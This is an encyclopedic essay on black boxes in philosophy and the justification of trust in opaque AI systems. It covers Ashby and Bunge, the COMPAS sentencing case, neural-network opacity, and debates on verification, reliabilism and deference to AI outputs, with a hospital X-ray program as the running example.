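# Black boxes in philosophy and the verification of AI systems

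## What a black box is and who faces one

A black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. Its inner workings may be secret, too complicated to follow, or irrelevant to the observer's purpose. Engineers spread the term during the Second World War. Today it comes up most often in discussions of artificial intelligence, because many programs that learn from data give useful answers in ways that people struggle to trace. Philosophers are interested because people act on those answers anyway. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the subject, Beisbart (2026) asks whether someone who bases a belief on the output of such a program has any justification for it, and where that justification would come from.

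### Terminals, dials and a sealed case

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), wrote the classic account of the black box in 1956. He began with an engineer who is given a sealed box and must work out what she can about its contents. She may apply any voltage she likes to its input terminals and take readings at its output terminals. The problem arose in practice when a secret bomb-sight became faulty and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought the problem was far more common than these engineering cases suggest. A doctor faces it when questioning a patient with brain damage and listening to the replies, and so does a child finding out what a door handle does to the latch.

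The investigator keeps what Ashby called a protocol, a timed list of inputs and outputs. In Ashby's example, the box is a device from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the investigator does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch and the note rises to 480. Then he accidentally hits a button and the box warms by 20 degrees. Ashby held that everything anyone can learn about the box from outside comes from reworking such a list, and that different mechanisms can produce the same list. He also saw that the observer has to choose what to record, because any real object has endlessly many properties that someone could prod or measure. What counts as an input is therefore partly the observer's decision. With a medical program, for example, the observer has to decide whether the make of the scanner is an input.

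Mario Bunge, an Argentine philosopher trained in physics, turned the idea into a general mathematical theory in 1963. The theory ignores the box's structure and includes only a stimulus, a response, and a rule that makes the response depend on the stimulus, possibly on its whole course over time. Boxes that pass a signal on unchanged, damp it or amplify it are all special cases. Bunge called the theory superficial, and meant this as a description. In *Phenomenological Theories*, he says that scientific theories can have the same character. The dials on the outside of the box correspond to observable properties, and the pieces inside to hypothetical ones such as atomic weight. Thermodynamics keeps to observable properties, since it can relate heat and pressure without mentioning atoms. So does the kind of psychology that relates stimulus to response and leaves out the will.

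### Leaving the box closed

Thermodynamics is respectable physics, which suggests that ignoring a system's inside can be a sensible method. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, gives the example of a city treated as a source of pollution. To estimate the city's carbon dioxide emissions, one needs only the total amount of fuel that enters it. Tracing the fuel to particular buildings would take a lot of labour and add nothing to the estimate. Software testers do something similar when they compare a program's outputs with the expected ones without reading the code, even though they could. The method does not suit every question, since an official who has to decide which chimney to close needs to look inside the city.

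People also stop looking inside things without deciding to. The French sociologist Bruno Latour used the word "blackboxing" for what happens to a device or a scientific result once it works. While an instrument is new and unreliable, its makers argue over every part. Once it runs well, its users attend to its inputs and outputs and stop noticing the work behind it, even though nobody has hidden anything. They usually have some reason to trust it, but that reason comes from how it performed under particular conditions, and they can go on not looking after those conditions change.

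Other users want to look inside but can't. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a sociologist who studies technology, distinguished three obstacles that people tend to lump together when they call a system "opaque". A company or a state may keep the workings secret. The person looking may lack the training to read code or statistics. Or the system may work on a scale and in a way that nobody can follow, including the people who built it. These obstacles need different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert can make up for a user's lack of training, but neither does much about complexity.

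### COMPAS, a secret sum

COMPAS is a tool that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Northpointe, now equivant, designed it to help corrections departments with placement, supervision and treatment. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risks of misconduct before trial, any new offence and a new violent offence, each on a scale of one to ten.

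The best-known dispute about it is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report that officials prepared for his sentencing put him at high risk on all three bars. It also included a warning against using the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited the score, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation.

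Loomis objected that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. His expert witness testified that the sentencing court did not know how COMPAS compared a defendant with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider the score within limits, and relied on the trial judge's explanation that independent factors supported his decision.

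The justices knew no more than Loomis about how the program worked. One of them, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that Northpointe considers the algorithms trade secrets and that the court had denied the company's request to file a brief. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's case summary, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), adds that the developer would not disclose the algorithm and had not designed it for sentencing.

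What the company guards seems to be fairly simple arithmetic. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula for the violence score from the company's own documentation. With the weights numbered, it reads:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

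The last three terms are subscales, each of which combines the answers to several questions into one number. The company does not publish the weights or the method for calculating the subscales. A defence lawyer who had both could work out the sum on paper.

Rudin and colleagues do call COMPAS complicated, because its questionnaire gathers 137 variables and a typing error in any of them could go unnoticed. The company, equivant, rejects that figure. Its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different article, counts six inputs to the risk assessment and assigns most of the 137 to a separate needs assessment. They may disagree partly about what to count, since the three subscales in the formula above draw on 26 questions in total. On either count, the formula is still a sum that a person could follow.

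Secrecy still does damage here, because outsiders cannot confirm even the published form of the formula. Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, against their ages. If age enters the sum as published, the lowest scores at each age should lie along a straight line, but they lay along a bent one. The general score fell by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, and by only 0.021 a year after 50. So the documentation looks wrong, or at least misleading. But this inference assumes that for most ages the data include someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale, and the researchers had no data to check this for some subscales. Only the designers can confirm whether the documentation is right. Other researchers have found that simple rules using age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as the black-box models, so it is hard to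 see what the courts gain from the secrecy.

### Neural networks, where disclosure is not enough

A neural network can be fully public and still closed. It consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed curve f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

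In a network that reads X-rays, the first layer receives the brightness of each point in the image, and the last layer outputs a number that represents, for example, the probability of pneumonia.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with random numbers, then feeds in an image for which doctors have already supplied the right answer and measures the error E in the network's output. It uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would affect E, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces E. In symbols, w becomes w − η × ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. The program repeats this over a large collection of images, usually many times, until the error stops falling.

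Anyone who has the file of finished weights can read every number in it, and some developers publish theirs. But a person learns little from reading them. In the COMPAS formula, the weight on history of violence means something because a person picked that item before it had a weight. A weight in a network connects one unit to another, and its value is whatever training produced. A single unit may respond to several unrelated features of an image, and a large network has millions or billions of weights. Someone could check every multiplication behind an output and still be unable to explain why this image scored high. Beisbart notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why some of these models do so well on data they weren't trained on.

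### Four people around one box

A hospital might buy a neural network that reads chest X-rays and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. The vendor supplies a manual and an accuracy figure but keeps the weights and training images secret. All three of Burrell's obstacles are present, because the vendor withholds information, the radiologists have no training in machine learning, and the vendor's own engineers could not explain why a particular image scored 0.92.

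How much of the box is closed depends on who is looking. The table compares COMPAS with the hospital's program.

| | COMPAS | The X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The formula, the weights and the data behind them | The weights, the training images and the test results, but no ready account of a single score |
| Auditor (an outside examiner) | For Rudin and colleagues, the scores and some of the answers, without the weights | Whatever the vendor agrees to show |
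| Professional user | For the judge, three bars and a page of cautions | For the radiologist, the image, the score and the manual |
| Affected person | For the defendant, his scores and his own answers | For the patient, often just the diagnosis |

A user can know some things that the developer doesn't. A radiologist can look at the X-ray herself, examine the patient, and find out a week later what was wrong. She may also know that the hospital replaced its scanner last month, which the developer may not. The philosopher Paul Humphreys allowed for such differences when he defined epistemic opacity as a relation between a process and a particular person at a particular time.

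### Grounds for believing an output

Suppose the program gives an image a score of 0.92 for pneumonia, the radiologist accepts the result, and the patient does have pneumonia. The radiologist's belief is true, but if the program had been issuing random numbers, it would have been true by luck. Justification is what makes it reasonable to believe an output. It doesn't require the output to be true, so she could be justified even when the program was wrong.

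Reliability is a program's tendency to give correct outputs over a stated range of cases. A reliability figure means little without that range, because a program that is right about 95 adults in 100 may do much worse with infants.

The most familiar way to justify trusting a reliable system is to point to its track record. Beisbart gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of these predictions are very accurate. Beisbart thinks people are therefore justified in believing its next prediction, or at least in treating it as an excellent approximation. This argument requires that someone has checked the predictions, but not that anyone can follow the calculation. On the first day, the hospital has only the vendor's figure in place of such a check.

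Engineers use "verification" narrowly to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, an explicit statement of what counts as a correct output. They use "validation" to mean checking whether the system is right about the world for its purpose. The vendor's specification might count a score as correct when it agrees with the verdict of three radiologists on a set of test images. A program could agree with them every time and pass verification even if all three had missed the same faint pneumonias. It would then fail validation, because the hospital wants to find pneumonia, and agreement with the radiologists is only a proxy for that. Similarly, an audit could show that COMPAS calculates its scores correctly but leave open whether a score built for planning supervision and treatment should be used in a sentencing hearing.

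People who write about AI often use "verification" more loosely, to cover both kinds of checking and much else. In this wide sense, a verification control is any procedure whose result gives a user, or someone acting for the user, evidence for or against relying on a system's outputs. Examples include a second reading by a radiologist and a trial on last year's X-rays, for which the hospital already knows the patients' outcomes. The trial doesn't change the program, but it gives the hospital better reason to trust the scores or to reject the program.

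## What users of opaque systems cannot know

Burrell distinguished secrecy, lack of training and complexity as the three obstacles that prevent a user from seeing inside a program. Philosophers have also tried to state exactly what such a user is missing. Most of them start from Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations, programs that calculate step by step how something like the atmosphere would behave.

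### Humphreys' two definitions

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was replying to two philosophers, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who thought that simulations raised hardly any new problems for philosophy. He answered that computers push people away from the centre of science. Before the 1940s, he argued, scientists could not automate the route from a theory to its applications so thoroughly that parts of it became inaccessible to everyone. He offered two definitions:

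- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if, at t, X does not know every element of it that matters for knowledge.
- A process is *essentially opaque* to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

Both definitions are all-or-nothing. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if there is even one relevant element they don't know at that time, so it is opaque to a radiologist who lacks one element in a million, just as it is to one who knows nothing. Humphreys remarks that readers who want a notion of partial opacity can construct one.

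X need not be an individual. Humphreys says that most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce, so pooling what the vendor's engineers know would not help. The time matters because people can learn about a system and can also lose that knowledge, for instance when a vendor replaces the network with an updated one. Progress in mathematics can also remove opacity. If somebody found an exact solution to equations that scientists now have to solve by brute calculation, the opaque steps between the model and its application would disappear.

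It is harder to say which elements matter. Humphreys says only that this depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds trivial. It also seems to depend on the question. If the radiologist wants to know whether the X-ray program calculated its score as designed, the individual multiplications matter. If she wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia, she could do without most of them, but she would like to know what in the image raised the score. Patients too ill to leave their beds often have their X-rays taken with a portable machine. A network could learn to recognise images from that machine instead of the disease, and a radiologist who had never thought of this would not know to ask whether it had.

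### Access and survey

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make Humphreys' definitions more precise. They treat a computation as an argument from premises to a conclusion, and the elements that matter are the steps that justify the conclusion. The number of steps a person must go through depends on what she already knows. Someone who understands a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, can take its result as a single step. An expert who knows the hardware and writes a few lines of machine code that print "hello world" can justify everything that happens, so the process is not opaque to her.

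On this account, a person can fall short in two ways. She may lack access to the steps, because the machine generates and discards them faster than she can take them in or because her memory is too small. Or she may have every step in front of her but be unable to check them all. In the second case, the justification lacks what Durán and Formanek call surveyability, a term they borrow from the philosophy of mathematics. A justification is surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in a finite time, and how much time is too much depends on the person.

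The hospital lacks access to the X-ray program's workings because the vendor keeps them secret. If the vendor handed over the weights and a log of every intermediate number, the hospital would have access but still could not survey the calculation. If the network performs three billion multiplications for each image, a clerk checking one per second without a break would need about 95 years to check a single image's calculation.

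Durán and Formanek's wording does not quite fit this case. They call a process opaque to someone who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps. Read literally, this requires both failures, so the network would stop being opaque as soon as the vendor released the log. But their definition of essential opacity requires only that the person cannot have both access and the ability to survey the steps, and their discussion supports that reading. It seems best to count either failure as opacity.

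They also ask what "impossible" means in Humphreys' second definition. If it means logically impossible, hardly any process qualifies, since there is no contradiction in a person checking three billion multiplications in an hour. If it means impossible given the essence of a human being, the definition requires an account of that essence, which philosophers have disagreed about since Aristotle. If it means physically impossible, the answer depends on which physical theory one adopts. They settle for a common-sense reading, on which a process is essentially opaque if people with finite time, space and mental capacity could not justify all of its steps.

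Julian Newman, another critic of Humphreys, blames opacity on bad engineering. He argues that well-designed software consists of modules, which let people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides things, because a programmer who uses a module is not supposed to think about how it works inside. Modular design also offers little help with what the X-ray network has learned, since no engineer divided the task of recognising pneumonia into modules.

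If most scientific computing is essentially opaque, and justification requires surveying the steps, scientists are not justified in believing most of their computed results. Durán and Formanek reject that requirement and argue that evidence of a program's reliability can justify believing its results. What the user is missing is a separate question from whether they are right.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

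A person can also know a program at one level and not at another. In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three things that might be transparent. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022) describes them as the high-level rules a program follows, how the code carries out those rules, and what the machine, including its hardware, actually did on a particular run. The table applies them to a weather simulation and to the X-ray program.

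| | Weather simulation | X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Scientists chose the equations and the method for solving them | Nobody can state the rules that lead from features of an image to a score |
| Realisation in code | A programmer can point to the lines that handle wind or pressure | Engineers can read the software, but cannot say which weights carry out which rule |
| Run | Far too many steps for anyone to check | Also too many to check, and the radiologist may not know that the hospital's system compressed the image on its way from the scanner |

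Humphreys' worry about simulations falls mostly in the bottom row. Duede does not find it very troubling, because scientists understand the equations, the numerical method and the conditions under which it works, and could in principle do the calculation by hand. With a neural network, there are gaps in the upper rows as well.

An engineer who reruns the X-ray program on a second computer and gets the same score of 0.92 has some evidence that the hardware did not fail, but she has learned nothing about why the image scored high.

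### How a network learned and what it learned

Neural networks require a distinction that simulations do not, because simulations do not acquire their rules by training. The philosopher of science Florian Boge separated opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) call the first "learning opacity", which means not understanding how the network's weights developed during training. They call the second "prediction opacity", which means not knowing which patterns in the world the finished network encodes.

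Training a network is hard to understand, even though the rule for updating the weights fits on one line and engineers can record every change. Stein and Raidl point to three reasons. The outcome can depend heavily on the random numbers with which the weights start. Each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, so effects feed back on themselves. The course of training is also sensitive to the particular data. Even researchers who can watch the whole process are sometimes surprised, as when a network memorises its examples and only much later, and rather suddenly, begins to do well on new ones. Stein and Raidl think some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing its causes would mean changing how networks learn.

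If the vendor trains the X-ray network twice on the same images from different random starting weights, the final weights will differ in ways the engineers cannot predict. Both networks might agree with the specialists on 95% of test images and still disagree with each other about an unusual lung. Because the engineers don't know how the weights developed, it is then harder for them to say what either network has learned.

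For the radiologist, though, what the network has learned matters much more than how its weights changed during training. If she knew that it responded only to the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes, she would not need the history of its weights. Even with a complete history, she would not know whether it responds to the portable machine. Some facts about training are still useful to her, such as whether the images came only from adults, but the vendor could tell her that without anyone understanding the training dynamics.

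### Relying on other people

People face the same kinds of ignorance outside computing. A writer at the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people recognised opaque processes, in Humphreys' sense, long before simulations existed. For centuries they used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms in nature and in the mind when they could see the beginning and end but not the workings. People cannot observe most of what happens in their own brains. Everyone also relies on doctors, pilots and accountants whose reasoning they could not reproduce.

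John Hardwig, who started the modern discussion of this dependence in 1985, argued that it is a normal condition of knowledge that even scientists cannot escape. When a team produces a result, sometimes no member can vouch for all of it. Hardwig argued that either only the team knows the result, or individual members can know it even though trust in colleagues replaces part of their evidence. But he also held that "the chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere" (quoted in Duede), and that it must end with a person who has the evidence. For example, a physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it and referees have approved the proof. Her acceptance is sound because there is a proof and somebody has followed it.

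In the hospital, the patient relies on the radiologist, the radiologist on the program, and both on the vendor. The person at the vendor who compared the program's scores with diagnoses can know how often it is right, but no one knows why this patient's image scored 0.92. Whether this matters depends on whether a good record can count as the evidence that Hardwig demanded or somebody must also have reasons for the individual result.

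Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, asked for less than Hardwig at the start of the chain. He argued in 1993 that people are entitled to accept a statement that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have a stronger reason not to. An entitlement, in his sense, is a right to believe that does not depend on having a reason to offer. A visitor who asks the way to the station and hears "second left" may believe the answer, even though she normally has no evidence about whether the person answering is honest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* notes that such a notion allows young children and animals to have basic knowledge, although they could not defend it. Burge's reason for the entitlement is roughly that an intelligible message comes, as far as one can tell, from a rational source, and that rational sources tend to aim at truth. The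 entitlement lapses when the hearer acquires a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens her justification, such as evidence that the person giving directions is drunk.

In *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, Symons and Alvarado (2019) argue that the default trust we place in people's intelligible statements should not extend to those a computer displays. They hold that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory, and that without these a simulation is little better than speculation. In their view, science has stricter norms than everyday conversation, so the trust we give someone when asking for directions is not enough for accepting a scientific result.

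The X-ray program shows another difficulty with the extension. The radiologist perfectly understands the display "Pneumonia: 0.92", but a programmer wrote the word and the layout, and the number would look just as sensible if the weights were random. Her understanding of the display is therefore no sign that anything rational produced the number. In human speakers, by contrast, the ability to form a sentence and the ability to judge its truth usually go together to some extent.

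Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, give another reason for treating software as a special case. Programs contain many forks, where the program does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. A program with 100 independent forks has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Symons and Horner argue that scientists can work out how errors are distributed in many other kinds of inquiry, but that this complexity limits the usual methods of correcting errors in software. The argument applies best to ordinary software, such as the code that loads and resizes the X-ray. The network itself performs much the same sequence of operations on every image, and its errors are hard to predict because its weights are numerous and hard to interpret.

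Symons and Alvarado are persuasive about the hospital's decision to adopt the program, but it would be harsh to apply their standard to everyone who relies on its results. A patient who believes a diagnosis without engineering evidence does not seem unreasonable. People can trust pocket calculators without a second thought because many others have tested them and would have complained about errors. Trusting by default makes sense where somebody has already done that testing, but nobody at the hospital has done it on the program's first day there.

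### Neither thermometer nor expert

Duede argues that the X-ray program is not just another instrument or colleague of the kind radiologists already depend on. He agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), but thinks that philosophers cannot justify this reliance by comparing it to reliance on instruments or colleagues.

Some instruments work by a physical process that connects them to what they measure. The mercury in a thermometer expands as it warms, and a Geiger counter registers a charge when radiation passes through its gas. People can rely on such an instrument without understanding it, as seventeenth-century astronomers relied on telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of lenses. The astronomers needed reason to think that a regular physical process was at work, and trials that showed the conditions in which the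 telescope behaved consistently. Duede argues that a neural network's reliability depends on the function it learned rather than on the physical chips it runs on, since that function would give the same answers on any working computer.

Other instruments, such as simulations and statistical tests, carry out a procedure based on theory. Duede says that to rely on these, somebody must know which principles the procedure applies and when those principles hold. Nobody knows this about the network, because training produced the network's rule without producing a statement of it.

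According to Duede, an expert's claim is worth believing because the expert has good reasons for it, which other experts can examine. People who cannot examine the reasons may rely on signs that they exist, such as the expert's reputation. Duede assumes, for the sake of argument, that a network has reasons for its outputs, but nobody can inspect them, so nobody can tell whether they are good. Some techniques estimate how a network's score for an image would change if parts of the image changed, but he doesn't think they are a substitute for examining the reasons. A radiologist who wants a colleague's reasons asks for them rather than inferring them from how the colleague would judge slightly different X-rays.

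That leaves the track record, which Duede also thinks is insufficient by itself. The record of deep learning in general is no help, because nobody knows how many failed networks researchers have thrown away. The record of one network on test images is better evidence, but networks that do equally well on a test can behave very differently in use. In many fields, rare and extreme cases also turn up more often than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test may miss many of them.

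This last step is the weakest. It would be strange to tell biologists that AlphaFold 2's record, which Beisbart finds good enough, gives them no right to believe its next prediction. Duede's argument works better as a warning about believing predictions beyond the tested cases. Even then, the contrast with telescopes needs qualifying, because a network with fixed weights is about as repeatable as a mercury thermometer, and early astronomers also learned the limits of their instruments by trial. But a few conditions, such as the temperature range, describe where a thermometer works. No one has a similarly short description of the X-rays on which a network works, so the hospital cannot easily tell when it is using the network outside its safe range.

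### Someone to answer for the program

Hardwig thought that people who depend on each other need trust as well as evidence of competence, because a colleague might fabricate data and nobody can check everything. Philosophers often distinguish this kind of trust from mere reliance on the grounds that trust can be betrayed, whereas someone who relies on a rope can only be disappointed if it fails.

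Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI disrupts the trust that science relies on. Most philosophers in social epistemology, the study of how people acquire knowledge together, accept what she calls the necessary trust view. It holds that scientists must trust one another, and that they can reasonably do so only because training, peer review and similar institutions keep them in check. Just as someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers, a biologist who uses a machine she doesn't understand trusts the people who built it, because they understand it and can take responsibility for how it works.

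According to Koskinen, no one can take full and informed responsibility for the results of an essentially opaque program, including the value judgements involved, because even its developers do not fully grasp how it reaches those results. An X-ray program, for example, has to trade missed pneumonias against false alarms. If a manager at the vendor chose the score above which the program raises an alert, she can defend that choice. But training may also cause the program to miss more cases in one group of patients than in another, without anyone having decided that it should.

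Koskinen considers whether the scientist and the program might form one extended agent, as some philosophers say of a person and a notebook, so that the human part could answer for the whole. But if that requires the scientist to notice when the process goes wrong, the scientist can do so only for blatant errors, such as labeling a seagull a toaster, and may well overlook subtler ones. Koskinen also does not think it is enough to reply that human minds are opaque too. Before accepting a colleague's claim, scientists ask for a justification that others can inspect, which need not resemble the thinking that first led to the claim. A network's output may have no such justification. This does no harm if the output only suggests an idea. For example, if a program prompts a radiologist to look again at the lower left lung, she can judge from what she sees.

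Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen sets too high a standard for responsibility. He notes that scientists can often avoid the problem, because much machine learning is transparent and simple models frequently do as well as complex ones. When they need an opaque model, he says, taking responsibility for it could require either fully understanding its inner workings, which he takes to be Koskinen's view, or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He thinks the demand for full understanding is untenable. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, even though they do not fully understand the child's brain, which is more complicated than any existing AI. And if responsibility required full understanding, no researcher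 could answer for her own conclusions, because she does not fully understand her own mind.

Peters also thinks that people overrate the reasons researchers give. Those reasons may be rationalisations, and other scientists accept them if they are plausible and fit the data. He would accept explanations of an AI model's output on similar terms, if they are reasonably faithful to the model and someone has also tested the model. He also worries that Koskinen's argument gives companies an excuse. They chose the data and the design, so they should not be able to disown the results by calling their product inscrutable.

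Peters seems right about blame. A vendor that sells a program to hospitals should answer for the program's mistakes, whatever its engineers understand. But the example of the child gives no reason to believe a program's output, since parents can be responsible for a window their child breaks without the child's judgments being reliable. The other part of his weaker notion, that the developers can make sure the system is reliable, would help. A radiologist could reasonably trust developers who had done this and were honest about it. The developers would need evidence of reliability that doesn't depend on understanding the network, and Peters admits that the checks on AI may not yet match those that scientific communities apply to their members. His disagreement with Koskinen is therefore largely about how good such evidence can be.

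### When to defer

Even a radiologist who has such evidence has to decide what to do with a score of 0.92 when her own reading of the image suggests healthy lungs. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) looks for a general rule. He begins with preemptionism, the view that an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons rather than adding to them. Linda Zagzebski and others have defended this view for human authorities. The argument for it is about accuracy. If the program is right about 95 images in 100 and the radiologist about 85, she will do best by always adopting its verdict, unless she can identify the cases it gets wrong.

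Lange thinks that the usual objections to this policy become more serious when the authority is an AI system. Its impressive record may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. It does not hesitate or contradict itself in the ways that give a bad expert away. And a doctor who sets her own reasons aside for a human expert's opinion can usually recover some of the expert's reasoning, whereas a bare score leaves her with nothing in their place. He therefore prefers a total evidence view, on which the output is one weighty reason among others. He turns this into a rule. The user should defer to a system that has demonstrated its superior reliability, except that she should withhold or reconsider her deference if

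- the question lies outside the domain for which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees; or
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

These exceptions are sensible, but opacity makes several of them hard to apply. For example, the manual may list the system as validated for "adult chest X-rays". The radiologist can tell that a six-year-old falls outside that range, but not whether images from last month's new scanner do, because the vendor has not told her which differences between images affect the network.

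Recurring errors are easy to miss for anyone who sees few cases. Suppose a program misses 5 per cent of pneumonias in general but 20 per cent among patients with a certain old lung injury, and a radiologist sees ten pneumonias a year in such patients. The program has a 38 per cent chance of missing at most one of those ten, which would hardly attract her attention. She would need records from many hospitals to detect the pattern. She faces a similar problem when she and the program disagree, because she has to know how reliable it is on cases of that kind. By Lange's wording, her own doubts would not count as a conflicting authority if the program is clearly better than she is.

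A user can sometimes apply the exception for reasons that the system did not consider without knowing how the system works. If the program receives only the image, she knows that it has not considered the patient's temperature or blood tests. But she cannot tell whether it has considered something visible in the image, such as a scar from an earlier operation.

Lange requires a system to show sustained accuracy, undergo continuing checks and give users a way to notice when an exception applies. He concludes that few current systems meet these requirements, but thinks that narrow medical imaging programs can come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question odd results.

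Lange's rule also conflicts somewhat with the total evidence view behind it. Suppose the program raises an alert for 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 10 per cent of those without. An alert then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by nine. If a patient's symptoms already made pneumonia as likely as not, the probability rises to 90 per cent. If they made it 5 per cent likely, it rises only to about 32 per cent (assuming that the program's errors are unrelated to the symptoms). The radiologist should believe the first diagnosis and doubt the second, although the program's output is the same. Lange's rule allows this if symptoms count as reasons that the program did not consider. But a radiologist nearly always knows something about the patient that is not in the image, so she would use this exception almost every day and seldom simply defer. She would handle both patients better by weighing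 the output with everything else she knows. To do that, she needs to know how often the program misses pneumonia and how often it raises false alarms in patients like her own.

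## Whether external signs of reliability can justify belief

A hospital can learn a program's error rates without examining how the program works. Philosophers disagree about whether such outward evidence can justify believing the program's scores, or whether somebody must also see how the program arrived at them. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has argued in detail that outward evidence can be enough, a view he calls computational reliabilism.

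### Tracing the path or trusting the source

The view comes from a theory of ordinary belief that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. He held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing that it is a barn, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. In thick fog, she would make too many mistakes for such a belief to be justified. Durán and Formanek illustrate the value of a reliable source with an espresso machine. A bad machine may by luck make a cup that tastes as good as one from a good machine, but the owner of the good machine can expect another good cup tomorrow.

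Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out the two positions as definitions:

- *Transparency*: a person is justified in believing an output just in case someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path.
- *Computational reliabilism*: a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and to achieve this people must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of various reliability indicators.

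A reliability indicator is a method, measurement, practice or expert judgement that is external to the algorithm and counts as evidence of its reliability. Nobody can trace the path from an X-ray to a score of 0.92, so on the first definition nobody is justified in believing the score. On the second, the radiologist may be justified, provided that the program is in fact reliable. In the published version of *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) uses "reliable algorithmic system" instead of "reliable algorithm" to include the social and technical setting in which a program works.

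"Most of the time" can refer to frequency or propensity. In an unpublished manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán uses frequency, the proportion of a program's outputs that are good. He later came to prefer propensity, which is what the program would usually do over an appropriate range of cases if they came up. Under the propensity reading, a program doesn't count as reliable just because it happened to be right the only three times anyone used it. But propensity is harder to observe, because it depends on what the program would have done in cases that never came up.

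Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, argues that theories which measure reliability by performance typically fail to say over what period, and that every plausible choice leads to implausible verdicts. Suppose a program was right about 95 images in 100 for five years, but only about 70 in 100 since the hospital replaced its scanner last month. Its overall record still looks excellent, but its record with the new scanner covers few cases. Frise concludes that philosophers should avoid reliability conditions on justification altogether. A hospital could respond less drastically by stating the dates and conditions that apply to every reliability figure.

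### Three types of indicator

Durán sorts the indicators into three types. Indicators of *technical performance* concern how people built, tested and maintained the program. The clearest example is validation. Researchers can validate a program that predicts the course of a disease by comparing its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. The track record of a program's components also counts. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs, uses best-first search, a standard method that had already done well in similar work.

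Failures can count against a program in the same way. Bugs in the software of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, caused it to give patients overdoses. On Durán's account, nobody had tested the software thoroughly enough to catch the bugs. The error messages were cryptic, the operators lacked the training to interpret them, and there was no independent safety mechanism in case the software failed. An inspector could have noticed all of this without finding the faulty lines of code. But the missing safety mechanism would have been worrying even if the code had been perfect, so it is better evidence of how much harm an error could do than of how likely one was.

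Indicators of *scientific practice* concern whether a program uses relevant knowledge. BenevolentAI's engineers built a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs into their system. When the system proposed baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, as a treatment for COVID-19, researchers could see from the map that the drug acts on a protein linked to the virus's entry into cells. Durán imagines a twin program that names the same drug from patterns in data alone. He calls such programs "just a bunch of data analysis", and thinks nobody should believe the twin's answer until researchers have related it to what they know about the disease and tested the drug in trials.

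Experts also decide what the words in a program mean, and their decisions can make the program specific to the place where they work. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments. He says it succeeded in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. He concludes that a program may be reliable only locally.

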